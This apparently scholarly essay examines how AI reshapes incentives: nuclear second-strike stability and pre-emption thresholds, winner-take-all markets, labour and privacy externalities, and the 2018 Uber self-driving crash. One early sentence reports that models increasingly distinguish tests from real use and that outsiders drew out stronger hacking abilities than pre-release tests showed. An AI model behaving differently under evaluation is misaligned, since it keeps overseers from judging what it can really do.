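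Partial reassurance may therefore not change the government's decision. If an inspection lowers its estimate from 20% to 10%, it still prepares, because 10% is above the 5% threshold. Making the country more resilient can help as much as better information. If the loss from being unprepared falls from 100 to 40, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and a 10% estimate no longer justifies preparing. Jervis similarly writes that states that can survive a surprise attack need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. When the United States debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought that letting the Soviets get the bomb first would make catastrophe almost certain.

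AI adds to the uncertainty because even developers do not fully know what their systems can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that outsiders have sometimes gotten a model to show stronger hacking abilities than pre-release tests found. A foreign government that sees only published test results therefore has reason to suspect that a model is more capable than they show. But it could also overestimate the model, because models score higher on tests whose answers were in their training data.

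More knowledge can make states less safe. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their nuclear bombers were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Likewise, a government might act in desperation if it learned that it was far behind in AI, and secrecy could keep it from finding out. Uncertainty changes incentives through what people believe, so whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the truth is better or worse than they fear.

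This argument about AI is theoretical. It relies on Jervis's reasoning about weapons and on invented numbers, not on records of how governments have planned around a rival's AI.

### Private gain and public harm

AI can create new externalities by raising the benefit of an action to the person who decides whether to take it. Suppose data about a customer is worth 1 to a shop and costs 2 to collect and analyse, while the loss of privacy harms the customer and others by 3. The shop does not collect the data because it would lose 1. If AI makes the data worth 4, the shop gains 2 by collecting it, but the harm to others is still 3, so the net loss is 1.

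Many people willingly give up privacy for cheaper or better services. If a customer understands the harm and accepts a discount that covers it, both sides can gain. But someone who uploads an address book also reveals other people's details without their agreement. The essay's privacy example describes a change in incentives, which is a public harm to the extent that it hurts people who had no real choice.

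A machine can give an employer an incentive to replace a worker whether or not the two are better off overall. Suppose a worker earns $40,000, a machine can do the job for $36,000, and the worker's next job pays $32,000. The employer gains $4,000 and the worker loses $8,000, so together they are $4,000 worse off. If the machine costs $30,000, the employer gains $10,000 and together they are $2,000 better off, although the worker still loses $8,000 unless someone compensates them. Competition can add to the pressure to replace workers, since an employer who keeps the staff may lose customers to a cheaper rival.

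Mosk's study includes a small labour example, involving outside researchers who earn bounties by finding flaws in companies' software and who had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. The shift benefited the public by bringing more scrutiny to other companies' software. The researchers could move because there was still much code the model had not reached, which may change as access widens.

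### Competition looks winner-take-all

Increasing returns to scale, which favour larger firms, can arise when a product is expensive to develop and cheap to supply. Suppose an AI system costs $1 billion to develop and $5 a year to run for each customer. If the development cost is spread over one year, the total cost per customer is $105 for a firm with 10 million customers and $15 for a firm with 100 million. The larger firm can charge $20 and make a profit, while the smaller firm would lose $85 per customer at that price.

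Monopoly can follow from these costs even if no firm changes its strategy, but firms' incentives change once they anticipate it. In a market worth 100, winning is worth an extra 20 if the winner gets 60 and the runner-up gets 40, but an extra 90 if they get 95 and 5. A precaution that lowers a firm's chance of winning by five percentage points therefore costs it an average of 1 in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

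Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether competition *appears* to be winner-take-all. Appearances matter because firms act on what they expect. Jervis describes a military parallel in which Bismarck's quick victories led European statesmen to expect that future wars would also be short and decisive. They armed heavily and sought allies in advance because of this expectation, although it proved wrong in the next war.

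Whether AI has this effect is uncertain. Mosk reports that on one US government test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos scored 57.2, while the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40.7 and 38.1. Anthropic had a clear lead with Mythos, which it had not put on general sale, but the two companies' public models were close. These scores are weak evidence about market shares. The spread of open-weight models works against monopoly because it shortens leads, and a lead of a few months is worth less than a permanent one. That spread makes misuse easier, but it may also make the race to be first less intense.

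### Incentives and outcomes in the essay's examples

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe AI's effect on structure in two ways. They first ask whether AI pushes decision-makers towards costly or risky choices. After their economic examples, they say more broadly that the harm comes from changes in the environment in which people interact and compete. This second description fits nearly every important technology.

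The cyber example fits the narrower sense well. The economic examples mix incentives with outcomes. Job losses and monopolies are outcomes, and privacy erosion results from many decisions to collect data. The essay gives a mechanism for each: cheaper substitutes for labour, increasing returns, and easier collection and sale of data. It leaves out how each mechanism leads to a public harm. In the labour example, that depends on what the machine costs and what the worker does next.

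The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If automation makes society richer but leaves some workers poorer, a government can compensate them without changing employers' incentives. If two states keep breaking into each other's networks out of fear, paying the victims would not remove either state's reason to break in again.

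## AI and the security of nuclear second-strike forces

Fear for its nuclear weapons gives a state a more dangerous reason to act early than fear for its computer networks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example combines a technical claim that AI could help states find hidden weapons with a strategic claim about how governments behave once they think a rival can find theirs.

### Deterrence by retaliation

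Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking by threatening to retaliate. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the rival's first strike. A state has a secure second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can expect to gain by attacking first, even if one has many more warheads. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls this first-strike stability. If both sides want to avoid war, neither feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War can still break out, but only if a government deliberately chooses it.

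States protect their nuclear forces by hardening, concealment and redundancy, as the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a Harvard Belfer Center policy brief. Hardening means putting missiles in reinforced silos and commanders in bunkers. Concealment means moving and hiding weapons, as submarines do. Redundancy means having many weapons of different kinds, so that an attacker who can destroy one kind still faces the others. The United States has silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Britain relies on submarines alone.

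In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second-strike force. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the command and communication systems through which leaders order retaliation. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the other side still launched.

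### From better tracking to pressure to strike

Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI could make states less confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Satellites, radars, drones and intercepted signals already produce more information than human analysts can read. AI could help analysts combine it quickly enough to track mobile missiles, submarines and command posts. In a crisis, a state whose forces a rival can track this way has reason to think that every hour of waiting gives the rival another chance to disarm it. Even a government that wants only to defend itself may conclude that it has to escalate first, as some historians think governments did in 1914 because of their railway timetables.

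AI could raise the risk of nuclear war before any fighting starts, by making nuclear weapons easier to find. No AI system would have to take part in the fighting itself. People could give the orders, and the missiles could be decades old. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, likewise warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controls a nuclear weapon.

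AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that AI is making political leaders more likely to choose war themselves. The more familiar fear is that a machine will decide to launch, but the commentary argues that leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives. In late 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launches. That agreement does not address the chain of events Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, because a human already makes the final decision in it.

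### The pre-emption threshold

A simple model shows why vulnerable weapons make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose a state loses 100 if its rival strikes first, *R* if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither side strikes. If the state thinks the probability of an attack is *p*, waiting costs it 100*p* on average. Striking first costs *R*. It therefore does better by striking first whenever

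*p* > *R*/100.

*R* is high when the rival can retaliate. If *R* is 90, the state should strike only if it is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If better tracking lets the state destroy most of the rival's weapons, *R* might fall to 30, and the state should then strike if it is more than 30% sure. The leaders' goals have not changed, but they now have reason to start a war on much weaker evidence that an attack is coming.

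A low threshold doesn't make war inevitable. For several years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, so it could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy attributes its restraint to ethical and political limits, including leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate such an attack. Under the model, another possible reason is that *p* was close to zero, because a country without the bomb posed no immediate threat of nuclear attack. A government that cares about the people it would kill also has a higher *R* than one that counts only its own losses.

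In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling showed how two states' fears of attack could reinforce each other, a problem he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose *R* is 30 for both states, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other has decided to attack for reasons of its own. Each would wait, because 20% is below the 30% threshold. But suppose each also sees a one in four chance that the other, even if peaceful, is nervous enough to strike when it sees a 20% risk. Each state's estimate of an attack then rises to 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%, or 40%, which gives both reason to strike, though neither may have wanted a war. If *R* were 90, the same 40% estimate would be far below the threshold.

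Estimates of *p* also depend on how each side interprets the other's doctrine. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently, and cites research that finds Russian thinking has historically emphasized pre-emption. A Western government that knows this may see Russian precautions as the start of an attack, even if the Russian government does not intend one.

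### Pressure on the weaker side

The model gives a different result when only one side's forces are vulnerable. Suppose a strong state can find most of a weak state's weapons, while its own submarines remain safe. *R* falls to 30 for the strong state but stays near 90 for the weak one, which would still suffer terrible retaliation if it attacked. The weak state has more reason to fear an attack, because it knows its rival's threshold has fallen, but little more reason to launch an all-out attack of its own.

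This complicates Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, in which a state that fears for its nuclear forces is under pressure to escalate first. A desperate government might still fire a few weapons to try to frighten its enemy into stopping. But protecting their ability to retaliate would make more sense for most weak states, and several ways of doing so are themselves dangerous.

A state can disperse its mobile launchers to make them harder to hit, but a rival may mistake the movement for preparation to attack. It can also delegate launch authority so that local commanders can fire if an attack kills the national leadership, though this gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. If it adopts a policy of launch on warning, it would fire its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack, before the incoming missiles could destroy them, so a false alarm could start a war.

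In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust an AI warning system too much to do the same. He also expects governments that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea's or perhaps Pakistan's, to be more tempted by automation than governments that are confident in their forces.

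Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider more extreme responses to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A country might build a "dead hand" system that launches its arsenal automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. The Soviet Union developed a partial precedent called Perimeter, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets fully deployed it. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders.

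All these measures make retaliation more certain and accidents more likely. If a dead-hand system fired by mistake, investigators could correctly call it an accident, but they would miss much of the explanation unless they also asked why a government had thought it needed such a system.

### Evidence that nuclear forces are becoming less secure

Most of the evidence that second-strike forces have become less secure concerns technologies other than AI. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press 2017), the article behind their policy brief, argued that technological advances were undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.

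Lieber and Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. They concluded that a plausible attack could eliminate even 200 silos. The table applies the 90% chance to an attack of that size, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left out of 200, on average | Chance that none is left |
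|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 82% |

At the 1985 success rate, one warhead per silo would have left 182 silos intact. Better missile guidance and more precise submarine navigation have since raised that rate. AI can add little to attacks on silos, because silos do not move and attackers already know where they are.

AI matters more for forces that hide. Lieber and Press pointed out that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could process the data faster. It had also trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. Lieber and Press still considered hidden forces a major challenge for an attacker. They thought powerful countries could keep their arsenals safe, but expected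 weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle.

In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange of letters with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the article gave no technically valid basis for its claims about American missile submarines. This is a serious objection to the idea that every arsenal is becoming vulnerable. It is less serious for the prediction about weaker countries, whose submarines may be noisier or have to pass through narrow waters.

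*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held in 2017 with nuclear experts and AI researchers, who looked ahead to 2040. Participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken nuclear stability, but not on how or why.

They disagreed most sharply about tracking. One group, made up largely of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another classifies as real. This group thought that most machine learning techniques are inherently vulnerable to such deception, so states could use it to hide their launchers. At a later workshop, policy officials and analysts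 suggested that a state could defend itself more simply by attacking the sensors and communication links that the AI depends on.

### Finding everything at once

Nine years after those workshops, Horowitz still found no empirical evidence that could settle whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. He thought militaries were too early in adopting AI for such evidence to exist. Current assessments therefore rely on physics, engineering and analysts' knowledge of how military forces operate.

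Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Radar works poorly under water because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it, and shipping is adding background noise while new submarines get quieter. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from many sources. These might include underwater microphones, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up slight wakes on the surface. Horowitz adds that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could give warning when a submarine passes through. But covering the open ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, which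 have little power, cannot easily communicate under water, and would have to stay quiet. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least another 20 years.

Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. States have many pictures of them, some from public parades, and can train image-recognition systems on these. But a launcher can keep moving after being spotted. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to 10 minutes would shrink the area to about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures. AI can speed up image analysis, but it can do little to shorten the missile's flight time.

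The 2026 war between the United States and Iran offers some evidence about such hunts. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Afterwards, American drones circled, looking for hidden missiles and drones before Iranian forces could fire them. The Americans could search for months and try again when they missed. In a nuclear first strike against Russia or China, an attacker would have only minutes or hours to destroy every launcher, deep inside a country doing all it could to interfere.

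Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not destroy them. Better tracking does not help against a bunker whose location is already known. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, perhaps by delaying a response while other weapons strike. But even a successful attack on the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

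A disarming strike has to succeed against all these targets. Suppose a country has six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 73.5% chance of destroying all the submarines, a 36.6% chance of destroying all the launchers, and a 26.9% chance of destroying everything. Winter-Levy estimates that a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

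The 73.5% figure assumes that the outcome for each submarine is independent of the others. But a new detection method might reveal either all of the submarines or none, in which case the chance of destroying all six would be 95%. An attacker would still have to trust the method without a full rehearsal, because a realistic test against the rival's forces could look like the start of a war.

### How much has to survive

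An attacker might not need to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says nuclear strategists disagree about the value of destroying only some of them. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

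The two views differ on how *R* changes as tracking improves. On the first view, *R* stays close to 90 until an attacker can destroy nearly every weapon, so AI would have to get very good at tracking before it affected anyone's incentives. On the second view, *R* falls with every additional weapon the attacker can destroy, so even modest progress in tracking lowers the threshold. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument therefore doesn't require perfect tracking if governments think in terms of damage limitation. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reports that optimists see a large deterrent effect even in a vulnerable arsenal, because an attacker can't be sure of escaping retaliation.

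Missile defence could make a partly successful first strike more attractive. It might stop a single missile, but a large salvo would overwhelm it, especially one with decoys. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. If a first strike left Russia or China with only a handful of missiles, defending against them would be more like defending against North Korea.

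### Countermeasures

States whose weapons become easier to find will try to hide them better, and many of the methods are cheap. They can build decoys that look and move like launchers, and play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. They can hang netting over roads and move the real launchers at night or under cloud. They can also make the launchers faster. In the earlier example, doubling a launcher's speed to 80 kilometres an hour quadruples the area it might be in, from about 1,260 to about 5,030 square kilometres. In a crisis, a state could destroy or disable the satellites watching its launchers, though this would be highly provocative.

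A country does not need the best AI to do most of these things, which is a strong reason to doubt that an advantage in AI will give a country a lasting ability to disarm a rival. Advanced AI may also help the side that is hiding its forces. Lalwani cites Edward Geist, one of the two researchers behind the RAND study, who has argued that militaries could use AI to deceive better and so offset gains in surveillance.

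But a state can only respond to a threat it knows about. Other states would probably notice if a rival covered the seabed with sensors, and would have time to react, but they might not notice if it ran better software on data it already collects. Winter-Levy also points out that states adapt at different speeds. He cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, according to which the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter from about the 1960s to the 1980s, and the United States became better at tracking them than most people realise. The United States still never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. If AI advances quickly, similar periods of vulnerability could open before the weaker side has time to respond.

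Countermeasures can also create new dangers. Geist and Lohn cite Status-6, now called Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone designed to carry a huge nuclear warhead across an ocean. Russian television revealed it in 2015, and most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. Geist and Lohn see the drone as a response to Russian worries about American missile defences and the United States' ability to destroy Russia's weapons. Horowitz notes that its existence is still disputed. If it works, it would preserve Russia's ability to retaliate, but it would do so by sending a nuclear weapon to sea with nobody on board.

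### Whether belief in vulnerability is enough

Geist and Lohn wrote that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". This follows from the model because *p* and *R* are estimates. A government that wrongly believes it can disarm its rival will estimate a low *R* and may act on that estimate. A vulnerability that nobody knows about has no such effect, which is why Jervis thought ignorance had made the 1950s safer.

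In the 1950s, many Americans wrongly thought the Soviet Union had gained a large lead, first in bombers and then in missiles. AI Frontiers says the mythical "bomber gap" and "missile gap" contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Neither led to a pre-emptive strike. The example supports the claim that belief alone can drive an arms race and make a crisis more likely, but it is weaker evidence that belief alone can make a government attack.

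Attackers and defenders also need different amounts of confidence to act. A government planning a disarming strike has to be nearly certain that it will work. Lalwani asks whether an American president would trust an AI system's claim to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon enough to risk the country's survival on it. Doubt discourages an attacker, but it leads a government that fears an attack to take precautions. If that government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival can destroy its forces, it has good reason to disperse them or adopt launch on warning.

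This difference may help explain another of Geist and Lohn's warnings, that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. A system with a 90% chance of success is too unreliable for a cautious attacker, but good enough to frighten the other side. Belief in vulnerability is therefore more likely to lead to dangerous precautions than to a deliberate first strike. Those precautions could allow a false alarm or an unauthorised launch to start a war.

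The danger is greater if the attacker is overconfident. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. He considers the first stage the most dangerous, because commanders may take risks in a crisis if they believe AI has given them an advantage in surveillance. Accurate information would help in that case, but if the weapons really are vulnerable, it would only confirm the fear that they are.

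### Deterrence as a test of the structural argument

The nuclear example supports the strategic part of the structural argument well, because in the model a better tracking system can bring two peaceful governments closer to war without changing what either wants. The technical part is much less certain. More accurate missiles have clearly made silos vulnerable, but nobody has shown that AI can find enough submarines and mobile launchers to threaten a major power's ability to retaliate. Small arsenals are probably at greater risk.

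Lieber and Press argue that the sensors and precision weapons the United States wants for conventional wars also help it destroy nuclear forces. They expect it to keep improving these whether or not it seeks a nuclear advantage, so its rivals would have reason to worry either way. This is one answer to the objection that states build counterforce systems to threaten other countries' weapons, and that the danger may therefore come more from a hostile policy than from changed incentives.

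The example fits less well with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view that changing one actor's behavior often leaves the risk about the same. Very few countries could hope to track a major power's nuclear forces, and the United States is further along than most. If it stopped trying, Russia and China would have less to fear. But they would have to believe it had stopped, and they could not easily check whether it was running new software on satellite images it already had.

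## Cases in which competition weighed on safety decisions

The nuclear example concerns how AI may affect states' incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's second question is instead how existing incentives affect the people who build AI or decide how to use it. Their main example is a fatal car crash that at first looked like a simple technical failure.

In every case of this kind, bad judgement could also explain the decision. An engineer may accept a danger because the safe choice would delay the company or lose the engineer a job, or because the engineer misjudged the danger. If bad judgement is the cause, better information or training should change the decision, and some of the mistakes should be overly cautious. A competent and well-informed replacement would probably take the same risk if incentives are the cause, and the shortcuts should mostly save time or money or make a product look better.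 Behaviour should also change when the pressure changes, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from the nearest crosswalk. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car. The human operator was there to take over in an emergency, but a television show was streaming on her phone.

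Zwetsloot and Dafoe, relying on later press reports, wrote that Uber's engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake in the self-driving car that hit Herzberg. They wrote that the car had detected her early enough for the brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its "incredibly brittle" vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress Uber's new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

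The engineers in this account faced both market and career pressure. Career pressure can exist in a company without competitors, but at Uber the two were connected because the unit's weak prospects put its employees' jobs at risk.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the fullest investigation of the crash nine months after the essay, in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

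| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 | The software classifies her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
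| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car was about 350 feet from Herzberg when it first detected her, and full braking could have stopped it in 2.1 seconds. The essay is therefore right that the car detected her in time. But the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

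By then it was too late for Uber's system to avoid her. The car was roughly 22 metres away, travelling at 43 miles per hour. At the software's maximum braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. If it had braked that hard at once, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour, which might have saved her life. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds. The commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right, because an emergency brake can only respond to a danger the software has recognised.

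### Why the brakes were off

The car had two systems that could brake in an emergency, though the essay mentions only one. Volvo had installed one at the factory. The other was Uber's driving system, which had its own rules for emergencies.

Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. Both companies gave the NTSB technical reasons. The two systems' radars worked on the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritise one system's commands if both tried to brake. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a similar test with a dummy on a closed course, the car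 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

When Uber's system detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second. During that second it checked whether the danger was real, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the car could still avoid a crash after the delay, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might lead the car to make extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

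None of the NTSB's findings mentions competitors or the chief executive, so they neither confirm nor refute the essay's account of the engineers' motives. Engineers could have wanted to reduce needless braking because it looks bad or because it is dangerous, since another driver may hit the car from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The figures don't show whether needless braking caused any of these collisions. Still, an engineer who cared only about safety might also have wanted to suppress some false alarms, but would probably not have disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking as well without an equally good replacement.

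By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which system had priority. Volvo's automatic braking now stayed active. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 miles per hour. Engineers were evidently able to remove the technical obstacle within nine months.

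Incentives would explain why Uber had not removed it earlier, since the work would have taken time from development. Bad judgement could also be the reason, if Uber had not understood how heavily it relied on the operator. Uber's actions after the crash cannot show which explanation is right, because the crash both taught the company how dangerous its tests were and made unsafe tests far more expensive for it.

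### The operator, the company and the state

The safety board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). She had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash.

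Blaming the crash on one person who did the wrong thing at the last moment is the kind of explanation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found too narrow. People are very bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, and they get worse as the machine gets better, which psychologists call automation complacency. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, although its supervisors rarely looked at the videos from inside the cars. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Herzberg might well have lived if a different operator had been in the car that night, but replacing one operator would have changed little over thousands of trips.

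The NTSB also named several contributing causes. Uber had assessed risks poorly, had supervised its operators poorly and had done too little about complacency, and the board traced all of this to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that job as well, without experience in safety management. The group had a drug-testing policy that it seldom applied. It never tested this operator, even after the crash, though investigators found no sign that she was impaired. (Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and the board listed her crossing as another contributing factor.)

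In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until then, one had watched the road while the other took notes on how the system performed. Uber had installed a tablet that made the notes easier to take, and it now gave both jobs to the same person. It told investigators that the change let it increase the number of test cars. A group with 100 operators on shift could now run 100 cars instead of 50, but each car lost a second person who could help watch the road and who might have told the driver in the crash to put her phone away.

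This is a clear trade-off between safety and performance, and it is better documented than the motives in the essay. But it does not show that competition led to the decision, because a company without rivals might also want to test twice as many cars with the same staff.

Uber knew that pedestrians might cross in the middle of the road, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect them. Operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. The company nevertheless tested software that did not expect them, and relied on the operator to make up for it. Misplaced confidence in the operator can explain this design better than ignorance of the hazard, which Uber had trained for. But that confidence is hard to separate from competitive pressure, because a manager who wants more cars on the road has a reason to believe that one operator is enough.

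Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" at Uber, according to Insurance Journal. His remark closely resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about focusing on the last step in a causal chain. But their chain, unlike his, extends beyond the company to the market in which it competed. To justify including the market, one would have to compare Uber with other developers under similar pressure. If most of them had kept two people in each car and set up proper safety departments, Uber's own management would be the better explanation.

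The NTSB investigated one company, but its findings on regulation allow a limited comparison with others. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test, and it had no safety rules specific to automated cars with a person inside. The governor suspended Uber's tests only after the crash, and the board listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing cause. Federal regulators had asked developers to submit safety reports, but did not require them or evaluate those they received. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Uber submitted its report in November 2018, eight months after the crash. Most companies facing the same weak requirements did not submit a report, as an explanation based on incentives would predict, although failing to submit a report is much less serious than running an unsafe test.

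### Weapons at machine speed

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's second example is military. Robert Work, a former Pentagon official who helped lead the National Security Commission on AI, knew that autonomous weapons carried a significant risk of accidents. He said the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A weapon that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that does not, so a government could decide that it needs a system it considers unsafe.

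Suppose a country would suffer 2 units of harm on average from accidents with autonomous weapons and 5 from being slower than a rival, and that it wants the weapons only to avoid being slower. If neither side has them, neither is harmed. Once one side has them, the other builds them too, because it would rather suffer 2 units of harm than 5. Both sides then suffer 2, and a country that gave up its weapons alone would suffer 5 instead.

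Work wanted to hold back for as long as the adversary did, whereas each spectator at the football match did better by standing whatever the others did. Two governments in Work's position can both hold back, but whether they do depends on what each believes about the other. With the numbers above, a government should build the weapons if it thinks the chance that its rival has them is more than 40%, because 40% of 5 is 2. Two governments that would both prefer to do without the weapons could still end up with them by mistake.

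Bad judgement does not explain Work's remark well. He already knew about the accidents, so a better briefing on them would have changed his mind only if it showed that they would do more harm than being slower would. Information about what the adversary was doing would have mattered more. However, the remark is weak evidence of how governments behave. It is one official's forecast of a decision the United States had not yet faced, and armed forces that want a weapon for other reasons will also find it convenient to point to an adversary.

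### Players who fall behind

An experiment can separate the effects of incentives from those of misjudged risk better than a crash or a remark can, because the researchers decide what participants can gain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a simplified race to develop a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster, so participants who were behind could use it to catch up.

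Players responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A simple evolutionary model with a small set of conditional strategies reproduced these patterns. The study concludes that attitudes to risk alone do not explain the players' choices. If players had only underestimated the danger, their position in the race should have made little difference.

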